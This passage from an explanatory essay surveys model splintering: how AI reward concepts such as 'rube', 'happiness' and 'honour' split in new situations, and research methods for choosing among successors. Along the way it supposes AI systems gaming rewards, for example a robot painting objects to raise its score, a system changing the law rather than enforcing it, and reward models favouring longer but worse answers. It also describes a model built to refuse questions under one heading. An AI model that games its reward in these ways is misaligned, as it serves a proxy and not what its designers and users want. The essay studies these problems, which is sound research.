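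An exception for one object can be correct. A reader of Armstrong's proposal pointed out that a factory manager might keep one rube and one blegg in a display case for visitors. A good robot would leave those two alone, although "sort every rube except that one" looks just like the contrived rules that naturalness is meant to exclude. The manager has a reason for this exception, but a robot that doesn't represent display cases or visitors can't detect that reason.

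The definition is also loose because a rule's simplicity depends on which features the rule may mention. "Grue" takes a long definition in English but would be a single word for people who talked about grue things. Armstrong notes that it matters a great deal whether a new feature is "temperature" or "divergence from standard temperatures". Someone also has to decide how much two rules must disagree before the difference counts. Armstrong would therefore prefer to speak of degrees of naturalness and splintering.

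How the AI system arrives at a new model also matters. Suppose all the red objects in training are cubes and all the blue ones are eggs, but outside training any colour can go with either shape.

- A robot that represents only colour learns to count red objects. It leaves training and goes on counting them. Later it begins to represent shape, but it still has a rule about colour, so nothing splinters.
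- A second robot moves directly from the training model to one with both features and the wider world. It finds two natural rules, "count the red objects" and "count the cubes".

Both robots had the same training, and every step the first one took was natural. But it settled on colour before it could represent shape, and so without comparing the two. Armstrong concludes that a system should always return to its original training to look for splintering. Brigandt's account of the gene has a similar weakness, since a series of reasonable steps can lead to a result that the starting point wouldn't have supported.

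Which features stop occurring together also depends on the new cases. Armstrong told Filan about a set of images that each show one digit above another. The training images show either a zero above a zero, labelled "zero", or a one above a one, labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use any curve of any digit to separate the two labels. If the new images show a zero above a one, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but a different one is useful if they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another.

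Armstrong told Filan that the formalism may be too general, and that he wasn't sure it was useful except as a tool for thinking. In his slides he lists several weak points of the version that uses category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the maps between them. He finds that this version handles changes of environment well but doesn't integrate features properly. This is a serious gap for the study of splintering, because a continuation is natural rather than contrived when it is "simple to state in terms of the features".

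### The word, the successors and the role

The formalism corresponds to the earlier account of concept splits as follows:

| Concept split | Splintered reward |
|---|---|
| The old word | the label in the designers' instructions, such as "rube" or "happy" |
| Past use of the word | the scores in the training examples |
| Cases that past use leaves undecided | new situations with no old counterpart |
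| Successor concepts | natural refactorings that disagree |
| The old concept's role | guiding what the system does |

Field's rule for sentences about "mass" also applies to this table. An object's score is settled if every natural refactoring gives it the same score, and otherwise the training doesn't determine it.

The number of successors varies in both settings. Armstrong told Filan that a concept sometimes has "only one real inheritor" and sometimes has several. In his view, temperature has at least two: the physicist's quantity, which relates a system's energy to its entropy, and how hot or cold people feel. He thought concepts in physics usually have a single clear successor, because the older concepts turned out to be approximations to something simple. But he added that physicists might have discarded other candidates, and the history of relativistic mass supports this.

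### Where the comparison breaks down

A reward function has to rank outcomes, whereas speakers can often leave a word unsettled, as jewellers do with "jade". Suppose the robot can pick up only one of two objects, a red, furred, dark cube or a blue, smooth, dark cube. The red-only rule gives the first a score of 1 and the second 0, while the mixed rule gives the first 0.5 and the second 2. Picking up neither is also an outcome that the robot's goal has to rank. The robot can't let both rules share the word either, because adding their scores produces a third rule with its own ranking.

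A system that acts on the world can also create the unusual cases, which zoologists didn't do when they redefined "fish". With the mixed rule, the robot could double an ordinary rube's score by painting it blue. With the red-only rule, it could raise a blegg's score from 0 points to 1 by painting it red. Neither the trainer nor the factory's owner would want this. Armstrong makes the same point about his police officer. The law stays fixed during training, but a powerful system might be able to change it, and could then find that easier than enforcing it. He thinks designers should treat this kind of splintering with extra caution.

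Leaving something out of a definition also does more harm when the label carries a reward. People with anterograde amnesia can't form new lasting memories. If a psychologist decides that "happiness" should require continuous memory, she can describe these people's good moods with another term, and they lose nothing. If an AI system with the goal of increasing happiness adopts the same definition, their good moods no longer count, and the system may sacrifice them for any small gain elsewhere. Armstrong would broaden the definition to include people with amnesia, but not a computer program that only prints "I am happy" forever.

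The formalism also has no term for purpose, so F, E, Q and R don't record that the trainer labelled rubes because the factory wanted palladium. If the robot learns to detect palladium, "count the objects with palladium" becomes one more natural continuation, with no priority over "count the cubes". In *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering*, a robot gets a reward for destroying objects of a certain shade of blue with a laser, and then detects that the blue cells are cancer cells. A person would guess at once that the designers wanted to destroy the cancer and used the colour to find it. The post stresses that a robot wouldn't normally improve its own goal like this unless someone designed it to.

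Armstrong does use purposes outside the formalism. He suggests extending "happiness" by asking why it matters to people. They value it as an inner state, so if smiles and inner happiness no longer occur together, the system should pursue the inner state. This applies the function rule to a reward, and it works here because few people would defend choosing smiles. It would work less well for amnesia, because people who value happiness as a pleasant state of mind will extend the concept to those without lasting memories, but people who value it as part of a life that makes sense over time may hesitate.

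People can also renegotiate what a word means, as astronomers are still doing with "planet". A robot with a fixed reward function keeps applying it, however odd the results become, until somebody intervenes. Designers could give the robot a way to choose among the possible successors to a concept, or to ask a person to choose, but they have to do this before they know which features will stop occurring together.

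### New inputs and new models

One reader objected that Armstrong had conflated meeting an unfamiliar input with refining a model. Suppose a program learns to tell cats from dogs using only pictures of black cats and white dogs, and so classifies them by colour. When it then sees a white cat, it calls the cat a dog, but its features and probabilities stay the same, so it has not refined its model. The reader suggested that splintering occurs when a system changes its own model, not when it receives an unfamiliar input. He added that most neural networks never change their set of features, so learning alters only their probabilities.

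Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since a method for dealing with one situation might work for the other. The reader answered that the two problems have to be prevented differently. Designers can avoid the first by controlling what the system encounters or helping it detect unfamiliar inputs, but to avoid the second they have to change how it learns. The reader agreed that the remedies, such as switching the system off, may be much the same once either problem has started. Armstrong said he was mainly interested in what the system itself could do at that point, without anyone switching it off.

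Armstrong later told Filan that the two lie on a continuum. At one end, a car painted a new colour is obviously still a car. At the other, physicists replace their whole picture of the world. His formalism can describe either, because M′ counts as a refinement even if it adds only new environments and keeps the old features. Concepts also split in both ways, as "mother" and "simultaneous" did.

This is a good reason to use one formalism, but the reader's distinction still affects whether a system can detect the problem. The cat classifier uses only colour, so it has just one continuation and will call a white cat a dog without any sign of a problem. Only a system that also represents the animal's shape has two rules to compare.

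### When the people haven't decided either

When a robot finds several natural continuations, the people who trained it may already know which they want. Armstrong gives the example of a robot that is meant to stack one toy brick on another but flips the brick over instead. Anyone watching can see that this is wrong, even if the reward function didn't exclude it. Likewise, the factory's owner can explain that she sorts for the metal. In these cases the trainers knew what they wanted but didn't express it in enough detail, so more examples or a direct question would help.

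In other cases, the people's own preferences don't settle which successor to choose. Armstrong's slides use a Croatian communist and Yugoslav nationalist in the 1980s as an example of strong but underdefined preferences. While Yugoslavia existed and had a communist government, he could be loyal to Croatia, Yugoslavia and communism at once. After Yugoslavia broke up in the 1990s, he had to choose among them, and his earlier loyalties may not have determined which he should choose.

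The formalism can express the difference. In the first kind of case, the new model splinters the robot's reward function but not the reward function that would describe what its trainers want. In the second, it splinters both. The robot may be unable to tell the two cases apart, because in each it has several natural rules and its training doesn't favour any one of them.

Armstrong's main example is honour. He imagines that the ancient Greeks had built an AI system and that Homer had programmed it to increase people's honour. Writers have since used "honour" to mean reputation, personal integrity, chastity, vengeance, a right to precedence and a code of conduct, among other things. Yet Armstrong thinks most people in an honour culture would have felt strongly that honour was one well-defined thing.

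Homer's system would soon have met cases where reputation and integrity didn't go together. It could raise a coward's reputation by spreading false stories about his courage, which would do nothing for his integrity. It could also help a man keep a promise that his neighbours despised him for keeping. Homer might have had a firm view about the false stories but none about the promise. If the system had then asked him about the promise, his answer would have been a new decision rather than a report of what he had meant all along, and he might have decided differently if the question had been worded differently.

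The purpose of honour wouldn't have settled the matter either. If honour was meant to make warriors stand by each other, reputation might serve well enough, because men who fear shame will fight. If it was meant to show whom to trust, reputation without integrity defeats that purpose. A Greek of Homer's time could have accepted both descriptions, since the warriors he admired were supposed to be both brave and trustworthy.

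Armstrong asks how someone might have advised Homer, and he rules out telling him to use modern concepts because those will splinter too. He expects the concept of happiness to splinter, for example. Today a happy person usually has friends, good health, some freedom and a continuous sense of who she is, but future technology might separate these. Armstrong thinks the question of whether someone with no sense of identity could be happy has no answer, so people will have to choose one. But he thinks some answers are clearly worse than others, and that statues of happy people should not count as happy.

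## How an AI system might choose among successors

Homer's system would need a way to choose between reputation and integrity once they no longer went together. For problems like this, researchers have tried making a system match its old model of the world to its new one, infer what its designer wanted, learn several rules and ask a person to choose, or act cautiously wherever the rules disagree. Only some of these approaches use the purpose behind a goal, and none can settle a conflict between purposes.

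### Matching the old model to the new one

An agent has an ontological crisis when it adopts a new model of the world in which its old goal may not be well defined. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that must keep part of a room at a certain temperature and defines temperature by the movement of atoms. If it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms. Its designers could avoid the problem by defining the goal by sensor readings, which stay the same whichever model the agent uses. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about the room, and an agent whose goal covers only the readings may tamper with the sensor.

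He tries instead to translate the goal, and tests the idea on a simple case. An agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it learns the corridor has five squares. In the old model, the goal square was both the right end and the square three steps from the left end, but in the new model these are different squares.

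The translation has four steps:

1. Describe each model by what the agent sees on each square and where each move takes it.
2. Look for a map from the new squares to the old ones and another map back. A map may link one square to several, with a probability for each.
3. Choose the pair of maps that lets each model predict the other's results as accurately as possible.
4. Score each new square by the old squares that it corresponds to.

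A program searched for good maps from random starting points, and de Blanc kept the best result of ten runs. The last column below shows his map applied to a different goal, which is to stand on the old second square.

| New square | Corresponds to old square | Score if the goal is the right end | Score if the goal is the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
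| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent goes to the right end, as most people would expect. But suppose the designer wanted it to guard a door three steps from the left end. Then it should stand on square 4, but the method doesn't use the designer's purpose, and nothing in the structure of the two models indicates that square. Even labelling the square "door" wouldn't help, because de Blanc requires the result to be the same however the squares are labelled.

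De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It also works only for models with a finite number of states.

### Inferring what the designer wanted

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward a designer writes as evidence about what she wanted in the setting she had in mind. In the paper's example, an engineer named Alice builds a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects it to meet dirt paths and grass, so she writes a reward that favours dirt over grass, but she doesn't think of lava. When the robot meets lava, it may go straight across if it follows her reward literally.

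The robot can reason about the reward as follows:

1. It considers many rewards that Alice might really have wanted, including some that penalise lava.
2. For each one, it works out how good the behaviour produced by her written reward would have been in the training setting.
3. It gives more probability to the rewards by which that behaviour would have been good.

If the true reward is w, the probability that Alice would write the reward she did is proportional to exp(β × V). V is the average score, according to w, of the training behaviour that her written reward produces, and β is how good the robot assumes she is at writing rewards. The robot then uses Bayes's theorem to calculate the probability that each possible w is the true reward.

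Because there was no lava in training, a reward that penalises lava has the same V as an otherwise identical one that ignores it. Alice's written reward therefore gives the robot no reason to prefer one over the other, even though her reward doesn't penalise lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated grids. The training grids were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and 5% of each test grid was lava. Robots that combined this reasoning with cautious planning avoided lava much more reliably than robots that took the reward literally. Another test resembled a concept split. Two sensors identified the target correctly in training, but in the test one sensor classified some squares as target and the other classified them as grass. The cautious robot headed for the target on which both sensors agreed. Both kinds of robot did worse when they relied on a classifier to label every square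 as dirt, grass or target, partly because it sometimes labelled lava as target.

This approach uses purpose only in a limited sense, because the robot infers which outcomes Alice wanted in training but not why she wanted them. In the blegg factory, it would conclude that the owner wanted ordinary rubes collected, but would still have to consider rules based on redness, shape and palladium. The true reward also has to be among the possibilities the robot considers, or close to one of them. A robot that considers only rewards based on colour can't discover that the owner wants palladium.

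### Learning several rules and asking for a choice

A system can also look for the rival rules itself and then ask a person about a case that separates them. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) illustrate this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with training pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand. A program can label them all correctly by looking at either the animal or the background. One labelled picture of a cow in a desert would show which rule is right.

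Their program is a neural network with several outputs, called heads. Every head learns to label the training pictures correctly, while training also pushes the heads to make statistically independent predictions about unlabelled pictures from the new setting. Rewarding disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a head that always gave the opposite answer to another would still be using the same feature. The program then finds the new pictures on which the heads disagree most, a person labels some of these, and the program keeps the head that gets the most right. Lee and colleagues usually used 16 labels, though one was enough in one experiment.

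The program was tested on photographs of birds. In training, every waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land. The table gives each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|
| Two models trained independently | 34.8% |
| Two models trained independently, then a choice using labels | 36.0% |
| Two heads trained to differ, then a choice using labels | 82.4% |

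Asking for labels barely helped when the models had learned much the same rule, because neither option was good. The method did worse on a set of celebrity portraits, scoring 55.0%. The best rival scored 81.1% when researchers could tune it with labels for each group, but 40.6% without them.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train their models one after another. The first learns in the ordinary way. The second minimises this quantity:

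error on the training data + α × agreement with the first model on new data

The number α sets how much disagreement matters. With two possible labels, if the models give the first label probabilities p and q, their agreement is −log[p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]. If p and q are both 0.9, agreement is about 1.71. If q is 0.1 instead, it falls to about 0.20. Training therefore pushes the second model towards a different answer from the first on new images, while the labelled data keep it accurate on familiar ones.

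| Task | Ordinary training | Training to disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Digits whose colour matched their shape in training | 12.3% | 90.2% |
| A digit joined to a picture of a car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Cancer images from different hospitals | 80.3% | 93.1% |
| Birds, with a less perfect match between bird and background | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Everyday objects in several visual styles | 50.4% | 51.1% |

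Two of the three largest gains came from tasks in which the researchers had made two features always occur together. The figures are for the better of two models, which Pagliardini and colleagues selected by accuracy on validation data. The unlabelled images also came from the same source as the test images. With unlabelled images from elsewhere, accuracy on the cars and trucks was only 58.0%.

The method fails if the new images are too easy to distinguish from the training images. The second model can then follow a rule as contrived as "grue", using the same feature as the first model but reversing the answer whenever an image looks new.

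In both methods, the person who supplies the labels chooses them to suit her purpose. Someone who wants to count livestock will label the desert picture "cow", but the system learns only the label, not her reason for it. If it is later given a picture of a life-sized statue of a cow, it needs another label from her, whereas a worker who knew she was counting livestock would not need to ask.

### The coin and the end of the level

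CoinRun is a simple video game used to test AI agents. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level, then tested with it elsewhere. The agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they often missed the coin and went to the end of the level. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal that coincided with the intended one only in training.

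In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an ordinary agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the end. Another agent also explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere, but received no reward there. From these levels it produced two possible rewards, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. One version of this agent pursued the average of the two rewards. For another version, a person chose between the rewards by picking one of two images, each showing a situation that one reward scored highly. The researchers then tested the agents on levels with the coin in random places.

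| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random choice among moves to the right | 55.50% |
| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| Average of both rewards | 65.42% |
| Coin reward, after a person's choice | 71.70% |

An agent that keeps moving right will often hit the coin by accident, so the first row is the baseline. Over that baseline, ordinary training added less than 4 percentage points and the person's choice added about 16. The agent with the chosen reward also turned back for coins that the ordinary agent ignored.

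Armstrong and colleagues say this shows the problem is solvable, but it is an early result from one game with two obvious candidate goals. After the person's choice, the agent trained for another 100,000 steps in the new levels. The ordinary agent had no such training, which may explain part of the difference. The algorithm is also proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it finds its candidates.

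More varied training can prevent this failure without any questions. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when coins appeared anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels, the agent learned to pursue coins throughout the level. But designers can vary a feature only if they already suspect it matters.

### Acting cautiously

If no one is available to ask, a system can at least detect that its rules conflict. Stuart Armstrong suggests that the system should become more cautious the more its reward splinters.

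Suppose Alice's robot earns 10 points for reaching the target and loses 1 for each step. A short route takes four steps, one of them across unfamiliar red ground, and a long route takes eight steps over dirt. The robot assigns equal probability to crossing the red ground being worth −20, 0 or 20 points.

| Route | Red ground worth −20 | Worth 0 | Worth 20 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
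| Short | −14 | 6 | 26 | 6 | −14 |
| Long | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A robot that maximises the average takes the short route, as if it were certain the red ground was harmless. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore had their robot maximise the worst case, which favours the long route. They admit that such a robot would also avoid good surprises, such as a pot of gold.

The choice between average and worst case can also determine which successor is selected. In the blegg factory, the red, furred, dark cube scored 1 by the redness rule and 0.5 by the mixed rule, while the blue, smooth, dark cube scored 0 and 2. The blue cube has the higher average, 1 against 0.75, but the red cube has the better worst case, 0.5 against 0. By picking one form of caution, a designer therefore favours one of the cubes, perhaps without having thought about either.

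Worst-case planning also needs a point of comparison, because a reward has no natural zero. If the robot compares every outcome with its starting position, it tends to stay there when it is very uncertain. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' tests, comparing outcomes with the robot's usual behaviour in training worked best, though they expect the right comparison to depend on the situation. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes other variants, such as applying the worst case to each state separately or to a whole route.

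This kind of caution doesn't take purpose into account. It can keep a robot out of lava, but staying put doesn't help if the robot is carrying medicine that someone needs soon.

### Recent work on agents and language models

If designers do nothing, training still determines the successor. Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects in mazes, such as a red cross, and retrained most of them to find another object, as reported in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They then offered each agent 276 pairs of objects. The agents' choices were fairly consistent. In about 90% of the pairs held out for testing, one score per object correctly predicted which object an agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and agents continued to value features of the first goal after training on the second.

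What Brown and Young wanted the agents to find in the new mazes did not affect this outcome. It resembles how habit kept the word "sorrin" attached to the blue shellfish.

Training can also improve a language model in one setting and harm it in another. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately built a model that, after further training on questions with one heading, refused to answer the same questions under another heading.

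Developers can't list every feature of a good answer, so they often train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers. The reward model learns to predict which answer people would prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that score well. Several reward models can fit the same choices and still disagree about new answers. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) reports such disagreement on unfamiliar text and finds less agreement between reward models that started from different pretraining runs. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models trained on the same data scored the same answers differently.

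A developer could treat such disagreement as a warning, or combine the scores. But models with the same starting point may share a mistake, much as the independently trained bird classifiers did. *Helping or Herding?* concludes that combining reward models makes their errors less exploitable but doesn't eliminate the problem, and *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) concludes the same about later work.

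High agreement with people's preferences doesn't remove the problem either. According to *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026), the best reward models match people's choices 94% of the time on one standard test and 84% on a harder successor, yet reward models can give different scores to equally good answers. Training can turn small errors of this kind into large ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) represents an imperfect reward like this:

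reward = α × true quality + (1 − α) × irrelevant feature

Suppose α is 0.8 and the irrelevant feature is length. A short answer with quality 0.6 and length 0 gets a reward of 0.48, while a long answer with quality 0.5 and length 1 gets 0.60, so the worse answer leads by 0.12. Training multiplies its odds against the better one by exp(0.12/λ), where λ measures how firmly training holds the model to its original behaviour. That factor is about 3.3 when λ is 0.1 and about 400 when λ is 0.02. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a general result of this kind, in which the influence of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as λ falls.

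People can give a reward model more information by marking some pairs of answers as ties, which is evidence that the difference between them doesn't matter. In an experiment in *Selective Tie Learning* (2026), 100 carefully selected ties raised accuracy from 71.0% to 80.2% on data where the irrelevant features no longer predicted people's choices, while 100 unselected ties raised it to 77.1%. Using all the available ties lowered accuracy on data like the training set from 86.0% to 84.2%, because the irrelevant features had been useful there.

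### When the purposes conflict

Suppose Homer wanted honour both to make warriors stand by each other and to show whom to trust, and never ranked these purposes. The table shows how each approach would deal with reputation and integrity.

| Approach | Evidence it uses | Use of purpose | Result for Homer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching models | structure of the old and new models | none | favours whichever successor fits the old structure better |
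| Inferring the designer's wishes | the written reward and the training setting | assumes one true reward | keeps both as possibilities, as if Homer had already ranked them |
| Learning several rules | training data, new cases and a person's choice | only through the person | adopts the rule that fits the person's answers better |
| Acting cautiously | disagreement among the rules | none | avoids what either rule condemns, or seeks a compromise |

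Averaging may not produce a compromise. *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that directly opposed rewards cancel out, leaving the system nothing to learn from. It proposes training a model to produce a range of behaviour instead. When four rewards favoured correct mathematical answers of different lengths, the model learned to write answers of all four lengths without becoming less accurate. A reader can pick the answer she wants. Homer's system can't offer a similar range for a coward's reputation, because it has to either spread the false stories or not.

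Questions to a person work best when they are about a case where the rules give different answers. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) extends this by looking for the smallest change to a situation that would make two models disagree. In the Homer example, the change might be that a brave man breaks one small promise and nobody hears about it. This damages his integrity but not his reputation, and everything else about him stays familiar.

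Asking Homer such a question is useful only if he already has a settled answer. The person in the CoinRun study knew that the coin was the goal, so one choice was enough. If Homer has never considered the matter, the system may mistake a decision he has just made for evidence of a preference he already had.

The methods that learn several rules have no way to record why labels conflict. Suppose people label 16 cases of honour, and nine labels fit reputation while seven fit integrity. Lee and colleagues' program would keep the reputation rule and in effect treat the other seven labels as mistakes. Those seven labels might instead show that the labellers have two purposes, or that some care about reputation and others about integrity.

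A designer could look for signs of this by having the system repeat a question in different words, or describe what would follow from each answer before asking again. If the answers change, collecting more labels is unlikely to reveal a hidden preference. The system could then report that its instructions don't settle the case, and it could postpone any action it can't undo. Someone would still have to choose, perhaps by a vote like the one in Prague.
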